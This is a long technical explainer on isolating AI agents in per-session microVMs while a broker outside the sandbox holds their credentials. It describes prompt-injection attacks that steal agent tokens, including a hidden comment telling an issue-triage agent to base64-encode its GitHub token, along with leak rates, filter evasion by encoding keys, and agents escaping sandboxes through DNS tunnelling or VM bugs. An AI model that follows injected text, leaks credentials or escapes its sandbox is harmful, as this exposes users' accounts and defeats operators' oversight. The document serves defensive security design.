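# Running AI agents in per-session microVMs with credentials held outside the sandbox

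## Why is it risky for an AI agent to hold its own credentials?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by calling tools, such as a shell or a web service, in a loop. Many web services require credentials, such as API keys, access tokens or passwords, to verify who is making a request. Developers commonly put these in an environment variable or a configuration file that the agent's own programs can read, so anyone who gains control of the agent also gets the credentials. One way to guard against this is to run each agent session in its own microVM, a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, and keep the real credentials outside it in a separate program called the broker. The broker checks whether each outgoing request is allowed and adds the credential to those it lets through.

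The model only requests tool calls. An ordinary program called the harness calls the model, runs the agent loop and passes each request to whatever carries it out. A session is one run of an agent on one task for one user, from start to shutdown. The sandbox is the restricted environment where the agent's code and commands run, which in this design is the microVM.

Most of the credentials that agents use are bearer credentials, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. As Ganesan (2026) explains in *Agent Authenticator*, whoever holds such a credential can use it from any machine, for anything it permits. Ganesan also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Of these servers, 88% need credentials and 53% rely on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard for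 granting limited access on a user's behalf.

### What makes an agent a worse keeper of keys than a program

A nightly backup script uses its database password as its code directs, and its developer can read that code beforehand to see how the script will use the password. The data the script copies should not change its behaviour. If the data can change it, the code has a bug that a developer can fix.

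Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* that developers set most of traditional software's workflow in advance, whereas an agent, by design, decides its next step from the task and what it has just read. Much of what it reads comes from strangers. The model receives instructions and data in one stream of tokens, and Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that it has no reliable way to tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text where the agent will read it, steering the agent into following the attacker's instructions. The attack doesn't depend on a bug in the code that developers could fix.

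An agent also has far more ways to leak a secret. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) write in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that a conventional application confines a secret to a secrets manager and a few trusted processes. An agent's stored conversation, execution traces, messages to other agents and user-visible output can each end up holding a copy. Some leaks may not need an attacker. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, counted 572 strings in public posts and comments that matched the pattern of an API key, from 101 agents. The study did not establish that the keys worked, and it also counted thousands of manipulation attempts on the site, so some of the agents may have been manipulated into posting the strings.

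Credentials can also leak through the programs an agent runs. A coding agent often starts other programs, such as test suites and package installers, and they normally inherit its environment variables. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, harvested 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines. According to Ganesan, the malware ran the AI command-line tools already on those machines and had them search for secrets. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes experiments in which hijacked coding assistants searched the file system for Amazon cloud credentials and SSH keys. When a command failed, the assistants worked out why and tried another.

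### A 60-minute session

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix a failing test in a 60-minute session. The session has two credentials. Calls to the language model are billed to a model API key, and a GitHub token lets the agent read the repository and its issues and push a branch with the fix. At minute 12, the agent reads an issue that seems to describe the same failure. Someone has planted instructions in it, and the agent follows them.

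If both credentials sit in environment variables, one shell command lists them and a second sends them to a server the attacker chooses. By minute 13 the attacker can use them from anywhere. The session is over by minute 60, and the test may even have passed, but the stolen credentials keep working until they expire or somebody revokes them.

In July 2026, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project, about API keys that contain special characters. Its raw text included an HTML comment, which GitHub never displays to people but an agent receives in full. According to Nakibly and Babo, the comment addressed the project's issue-sorting agent by its role, referred to a made-up "maintenance verification mode", and told the agent to run a shell command that would encode the project's GitHub token in base64 and store it in a variable with a harmless-looking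 name. The encoding, which is reversible, was meant to stop GitHub from recognising the token and masking it in logs.

### How readily agents give way

Such attacks are rare. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at AI agents and found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. But the most common goal, in 19 of the 43, was to steal the agent's secrets, and 24 addressed a particular agent that the project itself ran. The count excludes injections in visible text, so the true number is higher by an unknown amount.

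They then replayed all 43 attacks against five current models, with simulated tools. Four models never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, OpenAI's small and fast gpt-5.6-luna, complied with eight, including four of the 19 attempts at theft. None of the five complied with the Gemini CLI issue. This is a good result for the larger models, but a limited one, because each model gave only one response to each attack. An attack that needed several steps was therefore judged only on its first.

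Results were much worse in *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026), which tested three commercial coding agents, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop, on malicious issues built for the study. About 66.5% of the attacks got past every guardrail. The models themselves refused nearly all of the rest, and the software around them blocked very few.

The closest match to the failing-test session is an experiment in *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Agents had to diagnose and repair a failing integration test against a backend service whose error messages were controlled by an attacker. One message presented sending an API key to an outside address as a recovery step. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4-mini, sent the dummy key in 13 of 15 runs (86.7%), and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, sent it in 8 of 15 (53.3%).

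The same researchers also varied where the text appeared, using a simple research harness and the same two models. The agent leaked the key in 93.3% of runs when the service returned the message as an error, and in none when the same message was in a document the agent consulted. An issue is more like the document, which suggests that the minute-12 takeover is the less likely route into the session and the output of the failing test is the more dangerous one. The models were older than those Nakibly and Babo used, and a newer one might do better. But someone who runs thousands of agents, often on small models because they are cheap, cannot assume that the key will never leak.

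Fu and colleagues tested whether an agent could be told to keep its credentials private. After a general warning that tool output might contain unsafe instructions, their ten attacks still succeeded in 94.7% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% of runs with GPT-5.4-mini. An explicit policy that forbade whole classes of action lowered these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of matching legitimate tasks.

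An agent can evade filters that scan its output for anything resembling a key by encoding the key or leaking it in small pieces over many turns (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026, *Caught in the Act(ivation)*). The Gemini CLI attacker had already thought of encoding the key.

### The claim

Under the two-part design, an attacker who controls everything inside the session still gets no raw credential. That control includes the agent, its files, every process it has started and the virtual machine's kernel. A raw credential is the secret string that GitHub or the model provider would accept from anyone. From minute 12, the attacker may read all the memory and disk in the microVM and record its traffic for the remaining 48 minutes, but will get neither the model API key nor the GitHub token, because neither was ever in the microVM.

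The claim holds regardless of how well the model resists injection. This is its main advantage, because measured rates range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, the harness and where the text appears. It does require that whatever runs in the virtual machine cannot escape and that the attacker cannot get into the broker. Kenney and colleagues make a similar point with a five-stage chain in which someone introduces a secret, copies of it spread, an injection or an error triggers its misuse, an over-powerful token lets the misuse succeed, and a long-lived token lets it continue elsewhere. A system that never gives the agent a reusable credential removes the first two stages.

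Holding credentials outside the sandbox does not stop an attacker from misusing the access that the session legitimately has. The broker will still add the GitHub token to any request that its rules allow, because it cannot detect whether an attacker prompted the request. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) shows how a GitHub issue can trick GitHub's Copilot agent into writing a backdoor into a project. The attacker needs no token for this, since the agent's job is to write code. In the failing-test session, the equivalent would be a malicious commit on the branch that the agent may push to.

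### Zero trust and least privilege

Security engineers had names for both parts of this reasoning long before AI agents existed. The part about assuming the worst is called zero trust. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert et al., 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Under this approach, a requester gets no extra trust for being inside the network perimeter.

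If a sandbox contains a raw GitHub token, anything running there can use it, including the agent, the test suite, a newly installed package and a command planted in an issue. This makes the sandbox what NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* calls an implicit trust zone. The paper gives the example of an airport boarding area, where everyone is treated as trusted because they all passed the same checkpoint. It recommends keeping such zones as small as possible, because a checkpoint can't apply rules beyond the point where it stands. A broker moves the checkpoint to the sandbox's exit, where every request has to pass it.

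The other relevant principle is least privilege. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency and says every program should have "the least privilege necessary to get its job done". In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* extended the principle to every user, and people usually cite that version.

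An agent's token should grant only the access its task needs. An agent that fixes one test, for example, needs access to only one repository. In a 2025 incident that Ganesan lists, an agent connected to GitHub had a token for every repository its user could reach, and a malicious issue in a public repository led it to copy the contents of private ones into a public pull request. Holding the token is also a privilege the agent doesn't need, because anyone who has the token can use it later, on another machine, for unrelated purposes. To fix the test, the agent only needs certain requests to go out with a valid credential attached.

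### Keeping keys away from the programs that use them

Saltzer and Schroeder called this arrangement a protected subsystem, meaning a set of procedures and data in its own domain. Other programs can reach the data only by calling the procedures at fixed entry points. Several widely used systems keep keys this way.

The most familiar is ssh-agent, which has come with the SSH remote-login software since the 1990s. (The "agent" here is a helper program with no AI in it.) The user unlocks a private key once, and ssh-agent keeps it in memory. When the SSH client has to prove the user's identity to a server, it sends the data that needs signing to ssh-agent over a local socket and gets a signature back, so it never receives the key. Users can also forward the connection to ssh-agent to a remote machine. An attacker with full control of that machine cannot copy the key but, as in the 60-minute session,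 can misuse the access while it lasts, in this case by requesting signatures and using them to log in to other servers.

Plan 9, an operating system from Bell Labs, applied the idea to all of a user's keys. *Security in Plan 9* (Cox, Grosse and colleagues, 2002) describes a program called factotum, which runs separately for each user, holds a copy of the user's keys and carries out authentication protocols on the user's behalf. Other programs no longer needed their own security code. The benefits the paper lists include services that run with fewer privileges and single sign-on even for old, unmodified applications.

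Cloud workload identity also removes the need to store a permanent key on the machine. The cloud platform identifies a program by where it is running and issues it a short-lived credential. Ganesan finds that this works well for cloud services but poorly on developers' laptops, and that it does not account for a human who approves an action. The program still receives a token, and a thief who steals it can generally use it just as the program can until it expires.

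These older tools are not sufficient for agents, for two reasons. First, SSH and similar protocols prove identity by signing a challenge, so the key itself is never sent. An ordinary API key has to be included in the request, so whatever holds the key must also handle the traffic. Second, ssh-agent and factotum rely on the operating system to keep other programs out of their memory. This is reasonable when those programs belong to the same user and are not malicious, but an agent runs whatever code its task or an attacker supplies, and some of that code may take over the kernel. The keys therefore have to be kept behind a boundary that the session's own kernel does not control.

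## What does a separate microVM for each session isolate?

A virtual machine has this kind of boundary because the host, the physical machine's operating system, controls the session's kernel (the guest kernel) from outside. An attacker who takes over the failing-test session at minute 12 may then gain root (full administrator rights), but only over a small Linux system that the host can switch off at any time.

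### How hardware virtualisation works

A processor normally has two levels of privilege. Ordinary programs run at the lower level and make a system call when they need something from the kernel, such as the contents of a file. The kernel runs at the higher level and controls memory and devices. Virtualisation features such as Intel's VT-x add a guest mode that has both levels. A complete kernel can run there and manage its programs as usual, but certain operations make the processor stop the guest and return control to the host.

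The processor also translates every memory address twice. The guest kernel's page tables map a program's addresses to what look like physical addresses, and a second set of tables, which only the host can change, maps those to real physical addresses. The guest cannot reach host memory that the second set doesn't map. The host can still read all of the guest's memory, unless the guest is a confidential virtual machine, which encrypts it.

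Two pieces of host software run the guest, a hypervisor and a virtual machine monitor (VMM). The hypervisor switches the processor in and out of guest mode and maintains the second set of tables. On Linux it is usually KVM, which is part of the host kernel. The VMM is an ordinary program that sets up the machine and emulates the hardware the guest needs. The "micro" in microVM refers to the size of the VMM. According to Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*, a 10 GB Ubuntu system counts as a microVM if a small VMM runs it, and it has the same hardware boundary as any other KVM machine.

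When the test suite in the session reads a file, the system call goes to the guest kernel. The guest kernel finds which disk blocks hold the file and writes a request for them into memory that it shares with the virtual disk. It then writes to the address of the virtual disk's control register. There is no real disk at that address, so the processor pauses the guest and KVM notifies the VMM. (Browserbase, which runs web browsers for AI agents, describes the same sequence for a virtual network card.) The VMM reads the blocks from a disk-image file on the host and copies them into the guest's memory. The host kernel handles only reads from that one file and does not process the guest's file names, permissions or file system.

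### Firecracker, and what an attacker must get past

Amazon built the VMM Firecracker for Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs. Amazon made Firecracker open source in 2018, and *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists E2B and Vercel Sandbox among the hosted agent sandboxes that now use it.

KVM usually runs with QEMU, a general-purpose VMM with more than 1.4 million lines of code and over 40 emulated devices. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines when Agache, Brooker and colleagues described it in *Firecracker* (2020), and it emulated only network cards, disks, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller. Emulated devices have to interpret whatever the guest sends them, so a bug in any of them could let an attacker through. To limit this risk, Firecracker gave the guest raw disk blocks and no direct access to host folders, because file-system code is large and complicated.

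A companion program, the jailer, restricts the Firecracker process before the guest starts. It gives the process a root directory with only the files that this microVM needs, puts it in its own process and network namespaces (separate views of the host's processes and network), and drops its privileges. It also applies a Linux seccomp filter, which blocks any system call not on a list. The list in the 2020 paper had 24 system calls, with limits on their arguments, and 30 device-control operations, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 system calls.

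An attacker with root in the guest can send malformed requests to any virtual device. A bug in Firecracker's device code might then give the attacker control of the Firecracker process, but the jail would still confine that process. To escape, the attacker would need another bug in the part of the host kernel that the permitted system calls can reach. A bug in KVM could be worse because KVM runs inside the host kernel, so exploiting it may give control of the host in one step. KVM adds around 120,000 lines of code to that kernel.

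In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an OpenAI model built for security work escaped from a standard QEMU/KVM virtual machine three times.

Firecracker's jailer is optional. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox for coding agents that runs Firecracker 1.17.0 with its default seccomp filter but without the jailer. An attacker who broke into the VMM would therefore not be confined by a private root directory or separate namespaces. This matters more than it would in Lambda, because Tracekit Box keeps the session's real keys on the same host.

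Tracekit Box restricts the network more strictly by giving its microVMs no network card. They communicate through vsock, a virtual device that connects guest and host directly without IP addresses. Firecracker presents it on the host as a local socket. The host serves three ports. One carries commands into the guest, another carries outgoing traffic to a proxy on the host, and the third delivers the guest's settings at start-up and then closes. Without a network card, the guest can't send its own domain-name (DNS) queries. Ghosh cites a case from September 2026 in which an OpenAI research agent escaped a training sandbox's network restrictions by tunnelling through DNS, which the filter did not cover.

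### What it costs to start one

In 2020, Agache and colleagues reported that a Firecracker microVM started running application code in under 125 milliseconds and that one host could create up to 150 microVMs a second. Firecracker added about 3 MB of memory per machine, compared with about 131 MB for QEMU. These figures depended on a stripped-down guest kernel, and Ubuntu's standard kernel took another 900 milliseconds to boot. Firecracker handled only about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, although its developers expected to improve this.

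Recent papers still give start-up times of this order. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, and Ghosh gives a figure in the low hundreds, but neither benchmarked it separately. A tenth of a second hardly matters for a microVM that boots once and then serves a 60-minute session. It would matter if each command started a new machine, since a coding agent may run dozens of commands a minute.

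### Containers, gVisor, operating-system sandboxes and WebAssembly

A container is a group of ordinary host processes that the host kernel isolates with namespaces, resource limits and seccomp filters. All containers on a machine make their system calls to the same kernel, so one exploitable kernel bug can expose the host and every container on it. A stricter seccomp filter makes fewer bugs reachable but, as Agache and colleagues note, it also breaks programs that need the blocked calls. A microVM avoids this trade-off because its guest kernel can give the session every Linux feature without exposing more of the host.

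Google's gVisor puts a substitute kernel, the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry is a host process that carries out system calls itself and makes only a restricted set of calls to the real kernel. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, this resembles a virtual machine but with different trade-offs. gVisor wastes less memory because no guest operating system keeps its own copies of file data, but some programs run more slowly. Others may not run properly, because the Sentry has to reimplement every Linux feature they use.

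Operating-system sandboxes, such as Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, remove some of a process's permissions but otherwise leave it running on the host as usual. A typical policy might let an agent write to the project folder, read the system libraries and access nothing else. Prasakis classifies the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Grok Build as lacking a separate kernel.

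Wang and Zheng built their sandbox from Landlock and seccomp. It adds about 5 milliseconds to each command, needs no administrator rights, and allowed or blocked the right actions in all ten of their checks. The checks covered actions such as reading a forbidden file or connecting to an unlisted server, but not attacks on the kernel. They exclude kernel bugs from their threat model and recommend a microVM when hostile users share a machine.

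WebAssembly is a portable instruction format. A program compiled to it runs inside another program, the runtime, and can reach only the memory and functions that the runtime provides. The two usually share a process, so a bug in the runtime can expose everything in that process. Agache and colleagues rejected all such language-based sandboxes for Lambda because customers needed to run arbitrary Linux programs. A coding agent has the same need because it uses shells, compilers and packages with native code.

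| Technology | What the session shares with the host | What one bug can expose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The whole host kernel, less any blocked calls | Kernel bug: the host and all other containers | About 300 ms to start (Docker) |
| gVisor | A restricted set of host system calls | Sentry bug: a restricted host process | About 200 ms to start; some programs run slower or fail |
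| Landlock or Seatbelt | The host kernel and whatever the policy permits | Kernel bug: the host. Policy mistake: the user's files | About 6 ms to start (Sandlock) |
| WebAssembly | The runtime and usually its process | Runtime bug: that process | Ordinary programs do not run unmodified |
| Firecracker microVM | The processor, KVM and the VMM | KVM bug: the host. VMM bug: a jailed process | About 100 ms to start; memory for a second kernel |

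The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, who measured only their own sandbox and Docker.

### A disputed ranking

Prasakis, who built a microVM sandbox, accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but does not claim the same of Seatbelt. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, but that kernel also enforces Seatbelt's policy. Prasakis considers how it compares with microVMs a research question, with an answer that depends on the threat model. gVisor's developers object to ranking sandboxes by hardware. They say a virtual machine is only as safe as the host code it exposes. Device emulation inside the host kernel can be more complex than a simple system call, and the VMM often runs without its own sandbox. Unikraft, which sells microVMs, says they are the only isolation primitive that provides real isolation.

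Much of the disagreement is over whether the attacker can exploit a kernel. If an injected instruction only makes the agent run ordinary commands, a well-written Landlock or Seatbelt policy can protect the user's SSH keys as well as a virtual machine can. But the credential design has to protect credentials even when the attacker controls the sandbox's kernel. In an operating-system sandbox, that kernel is the host's, so nothing would then protect the broker. A microVM meets this requirement better, although gVisor's objection still applies to a microVM whose VMM is large or unjailed.

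### What "per session" adds

Everything so far would also be true of a single microVM that ran for months and served every user. There, the attacker from minute 12 could read files left from earlier sessions, or alter the shell's start-up script and wait for the next user's task. A new machine for each session has no earlier files to read, and destroying it removes whatever the attacker installed. Destroying the machine can't reverse anything already sent out of it, such as a malicious commit that the agent pushed at minute 20.

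Amazon sells this arrangement as AgentCore Runtime. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, each user session gets its own microVM with separate processor, memory and file system, and the service terminates the microVM and sanitises its memory when the session ends. A session ends after 15 minutes of inactivity or after 8 hours, and AWS starts a new environment if a later request uses the same session identifier.

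A session can handle many tasks in eight hours, and a prompt injection in one can affect the rest. The service also doesn't check which user a session belongs to. AWS leaves that to the customer's software, so a mistake there could put two people in the same microVM.

Lambda uses the same VMM, but its microVMs have a different lifetime. According to Agache and colleagues, each one belongs to a single customer's function and handles many requests in turn, for up to 12 hours. In their example, a function adds one to a counter each time it runs, and the count keeps rising across requests because the process and its memory survive. This reuse is acceptable if all the requests are equally trusted, but with agents, one request may carry an injection and the next may carry a different user's data. Knowing that a service runs on Firecracker is therefore not enough to know how long a machine lives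 or who used it before.

### Snapshots, pools and disks that outlive the session

Operators reuse machines because preparing an environment takes much longer than booting a kernel. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a container with three common Python packages took 17.4 seconds to become ready when its image was not yet on the host, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer that held the packages. Preparing everything in advance is difficult because the agent imported new packages after its first turn in 30.8% of the 6,833 sessions studied.

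A snapshot avoids most of the wait. It is a saved copy of a running environment's memory, and often its disk, from which the operator can start many identical environments. Sivaraman and colleagues restored containers with a package already loaded in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds, whereas importing the package from disk took up to 7.28 seconds. *TrEnv-X* (2025) reports that E2B also restores saved machines, and that sharing execution environments more widely cut start-up times by a further 35% to 49%.

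A snapshot is safe to share only if the operator took it before any user's work began. Every copy contains any token or file that was in memory at that moment, along with the state of the random-number generator. Copies that don't reseed the generator can produce the same supposedly secret values. Copies may also share the snapshot's unchanged pages in host memory, although Agache and colleagues advise against sharing files between machines because it helps timing attacks. Sivaraman and colleagues' method makes a separate container from a saved state and destroys it after use. They contrast this with systems in which requests share live memory, which they warn can weaken isolation.

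A pool of ready microVMs keeps sessions isolated only if each machine is unused or has been restored to a clean state before reuse. Otherwise, the next session gets whatever the last one left behind. Lambda keeps a few microVMs booted and unused. Because each takes 125 milliseconds to boot, it needs one spare for every eight new machines per second.

A long-lived disk can carry an infection into a new microVM. AgentCore can keep a session's files across a stop and restart, and Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, notes that several agents can mount the same shared file system. In Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in local microVMs, the disk survives restarts until the user deletes the sandbox, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*. AgentCore can also run several agent runtimes on one ordinary EC2 server in the customer's account. AWS's *Runtime Instances and capacity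 providers* states that this option has a different security model from the microVM option.

Tracekit Box keeps much less. The system disk is read-only, and changes to it are held only in memory and are lost when the machine stops, which it does after an hour by default. Only changes to the project leave the machine, as a patch that a person can inspect before applying.

### The host side and the network side

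Prasakis divides a sandbox's boundary in two. The south boundary protects the host's programs and files. The north boundary, which faces every other machine, has to stop the session from sending out data or attacking outside systems, and keep hostile material from getting in.

A microVM on its own mainly isolates the guest from the host. If it has an ordinary network card and no filter, an agent with root can upload the whole repository to any server without exploiting a bug. Limiting such uploads requires network rules enforced on the host, where the guest can't change them.

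The south boundary also has openings, because people want the agent's work back. Docker Sandboxes' run command mounts the current folder by default, so the agent can change files on the host directly. Some of those files are programs that the developer will later run without thinking about it. For example, the attacker might use the session to write a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically on events such as a commit. The session ends at minute 60 and the microVM disappears. When the developer commits the fix on the laptop at minute 75, the hook runs there with the developer's rights, which may well include access to the credentials that the broker was protecting.

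Docker warns that Git hooks do not appear in `git diff` output, and lists build files, editor tasks and the agent's own settings as other files that can run code. If the workspace contains a hard link, which is a second name for a file elsewhere on the disk, the agent can change that file too.

Docker also offers a clone mode, which mounts the repository read-only in the guest and gives the agent its own copy to work on. This stops the planted hook, but the agent can still read everything in the folder, including untracked files such as `.env`, where developers often keep keys. A microVM can't protect a credential that its user has mounted into it. Tracekit Box leaves common types of credential file and the `.git` directory out of the workspace, and doesn't apply changes to automation files without an explicit option.

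### Processor side channels

A guest also shares a physical processor with the host and often with other guests. In a side-channel attack, a program infers secrets from physical effects of other programs' work, such as how long a memory access takes, without needing to escape its virtual machine. gVisor's developers mention L1 Terminal Fault, a processor flaw that a normally running virtual machine could exploit against another on the same core when the core runs two threads at once.

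Agache and colleagues recommend turning off this thread-sharing, applying the host kernel's protections and never merging identical memory pages from different microVMs. They leave defending against attacks based on power and temperature to the rest of the system. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024) later found Firecracker 1.1.0 vulnerable to a fingerprinting attack that watches changes in the processor's clock frequency. The attack identifies what is running but does not read out a key. Still, a broker depends on these precautions much less if it runs on a separate machine than if it shares a processor with hostile sessions.

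### Why many developers run agents without a sandbox

Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used AI coding agents. Only 26 of the 68 (38.2%) were running their agents in an isolated environment. Seven had stopped doing so, and 35 had never done it. Of those 35, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good options and nine thought the benefit was not worth the effort.

Prasakis sent the survey, an informal online form, to professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and fellow students at Georgia Tech. A third of the coding-agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects adoption elsewhere to be lower. The survey also defined a sandbox loosely. The 26 included people who used full virtual machines or a separate computer, while seven of the 35 said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough. The 38.2% is therefore a rough indication for one group of technical users and does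 not measure microVM use.

Among the 33 current and former users, the most common complaints were having to set everything up again (eight people), trouble with ports and networking (eight) and slow or awkward file sharing (seven). These problems result largely from the isolation itself, because a new machine has none of the user's tools, a separate network hides the developer's test server, and a separate file system hides the project.

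SideKernel, the Mac sandbox that Prasakis designed around these complaints, eases each one by relaxing the isolation slightly. It mounts the current folder with write access. It makes any port that opens in the guest available on the Mac, which Prasakis acknowledges could expose a malicious service. A `save` command stores installed packages and settings in an image that later sandboxes start from, so a developer who saves after an infection may carry it into the next session. In Prasakis's own comparison, which tested for the presence of 23 convenience features, SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 tests, and three other local microVM sandboxes passed 12. The tests did not assess whether the features were safe to use, and SideKernel has not had a formal security review.

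## Should the harness run inside the sandbox or outside it?

A microVM protects the host from whatever runs inside it, so the agent's shell, the test suite and the project files belong there. The harness, which calls the model and passes on its tool calls, can run either in the microVM or on another machine.

Chase (2026), of the agent-software company LangChain, calls these layouts "agent in sandbox" and "sandbox as tool". In the first, a developer starts a terminal coding agent such as Claude Code inside the virtual machine, where it works much as it would on a laptop. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment puts Claude Code inside the isolation boundary in every configuration it compares. In the "sandbox as tool" layout, the harness runs on a server, sends each command to the sandbox over the network and receives the output as text. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* recommends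 this split because developers should expect prompt injection and keep credentials away from code the model writes.

### What an attacker captures in each layout

Suppose the attacker in the failing-test session achieves a full session compromise, meaning control of everything inside the sandbox, including its kernel.

| | Harness inside the sandbox | Harness outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Captured, unless a broker holds it | Not captured |
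| Conversation log | The attacker can read and rewrite any copy kept in the sandbox | The attacker sees the tool calls sent to the sandbox, and more if the sandbox can query the log |
| Control of the loop | Complete | Limited to sending back false tool results |
| Files in the sandbox | Captured | Captured |

A broker can protect the model key whether the harness runs inside or outside the sandbox. Docker runs the entire terminal agent inside a sandbox but handles its sign-in on the host, so the sign-in token never enters the virtual machine. An attacker inside the virtual machine can still make model calls at the owner's expense until the session ends.

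But a broker can't protect the loop. With the harness inside, the attacker at minute 12 could replace it with a version that skips approval prompts and adds hostile instructions to every later model call. They could also edit the local log so the developer who checks it at minute 60 finds nothing odd. With the harness outside, the attacker can still make the shell report that a failing test has passed, but can't switch off an approval prompt that runs on another machine. So the outside layout is safer even when a broker holds every key.

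### How Anthropic moved the harness out

Claude Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs agents for its customers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, from April 2026, explains that the first version kept the harness, the conversation log and the sandbox in one container. This made file edits simple system calls and avoided the need to design connections between separate services. But when a container failed, the session was lost. To find out why a session was stuck, engineers had to open a shell in a container that often held a customer's data.

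The container also held credentials beside the code that Claude wrote, so a prompt injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment" to steal them. With the stolen tokens, an attacker could start new sessions without the original restrictions and give them work. Anthropic considered issuing narrower tokens, but thought this relied on guessing what Claude could not do with one, and Claude keeps getting more capable. That is a good reason not to rely on narrow tokens alone.

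Anthropic instead split the system into three parts:

- The session log records every event in order, outside both the harness and the sandbox.
- The harness keeps nothing that it needs to survive a crash. If it fails, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.
- The sandbox receives the name of a tool and its input, and returns a string. If the sandbox dies, the harness reports a tool error to Claude, which can retry in a new one.

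The split also made sessions start faster. Previously, the model couldn't begin until the session's container had started and cloned the repository. Now the harness requests a container only when Claude calls a tool that needs one. Anthropic reports that time to first token, the delay between accepting a task and producing the first output, fell by about 60% at the median and by over 90% at the 95th percentile.

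The post doesn't give the delays in seconds or describe the mix of sessions. Some of the delay may also only move to later in the session. The failing-test session, for example, needs its repository almost at once, so it would still wait at its first tool call. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) says the environment now starts while Claude is reasoning, so part of that wait would overlap with the reasoning.

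Anthropic's account describes containers rather than microVMs. Pluto Security examined Managed Agents from inside a session in April 2026 and found that the sandbox was gVisor and that the agent had root in it. Managed Agents is therefore a good example of moving the harness and credentials out of the sandbox, but it provides little evidence of how well a microVM isolates an agent. Anthropic does use a microVM for each session in Claude Tag, its assistant for Slack. In *Inside Claude Tag for Slack*, derivai reported getting a root shell in that microVM. Anthropic replied that this was by design, because the boundary lies between the virtual machine and the host and between sessions.

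### The vault and the Git remote

Managed Agents keeps tokens from the agent in two ways. For tools that Claude reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the customer stores the credential in a vault. Claude's tool call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the outside service itself, so neither the sandbox nor the harness sees the credential. (Vaults can now also supply keys to command-line programs, by giving the sandbox a placeholder that a proxy swaps for the real key.)

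Pluto Security calls the vault the platform's strongest security property, citing Anthropic's post. Its own experiments confirmed that the agent could read environment variables, mounted files and the system prompt, so the vault doesn't protect a token that a customer puts in any of those places.

hi120ki, in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, points out a different weakness. Everyone with API access to a workspace can use every vault in it. If Bob starts a session with Alice's vault, the agent reads and edits Alice's Notion pages with Alice's permissions. Bob never sees her token and doesn't need to. The customer's own software has to stop him from choosing her vault.

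According to the April post, Anthropic uses a Git repository's access token to clone the code when the sandbox starts, and configures the local Git remote, the saved address that Git pushes to, with the same token. The agent can then push and pull without handling the token.

That doesn't necessarily stop code in the sandbox from reading the token. The simplest way to add a token to a Git remote is to put it in the remote's URL, which Git saves as plain text in the repository's `.git/config` file. The agent could then push without handling the token, but any program in the sandbox could read it. hi120ki's review says both that the local remote contains the token and that code in the sandbox cannot access it. Both could be true only if the remote pointed to a proxy that held the real token.

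Other Anthropic texts do describe such a proxy. *Managed Agents*, a public copy of the reference material that Anthropic supplies to coding agents, says that the token never enters the container. Git traffic for the attached repository goes through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after the request leaves the sandbox. Anthropic's June post also describes keeping GitHub tokens in a vault behind a proxy. *Accessing GitHub*, in Anthropic's public documentation, says that the service uses the token to clone and push and that the API never returns it, but doesn't say whether the sandbox can read it.

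The token is therefore probably unreachable, and the April wording is either imprecise or describes an earlier arrangement. Neither outside review settles the matter. A customer can do a basic check by printing the remote's address inside a session and searching the Git configuration and environment variables for the token. The check is worthwhile because Anthropic's page requests GitHub's `repo` permission, which on GitHub's older type of token covers every private repository the user can reach.

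### The default network setting

A token that ended up in the sandbox would be much easier to steal if the sandbox could contact any server. Pluto Security found that an agent set up from the quickstart instructions had unrestricted internet access by default. It also had all eight built-in tools and ran them without asking for approval.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* described unrestricted access as the default. The current version names no default and recommends the limited mode, in which the customer lists the permitted hosts, unless the agent has to visit sites that nobody can list in advance. It also warns that model behaviour "is not a security control".

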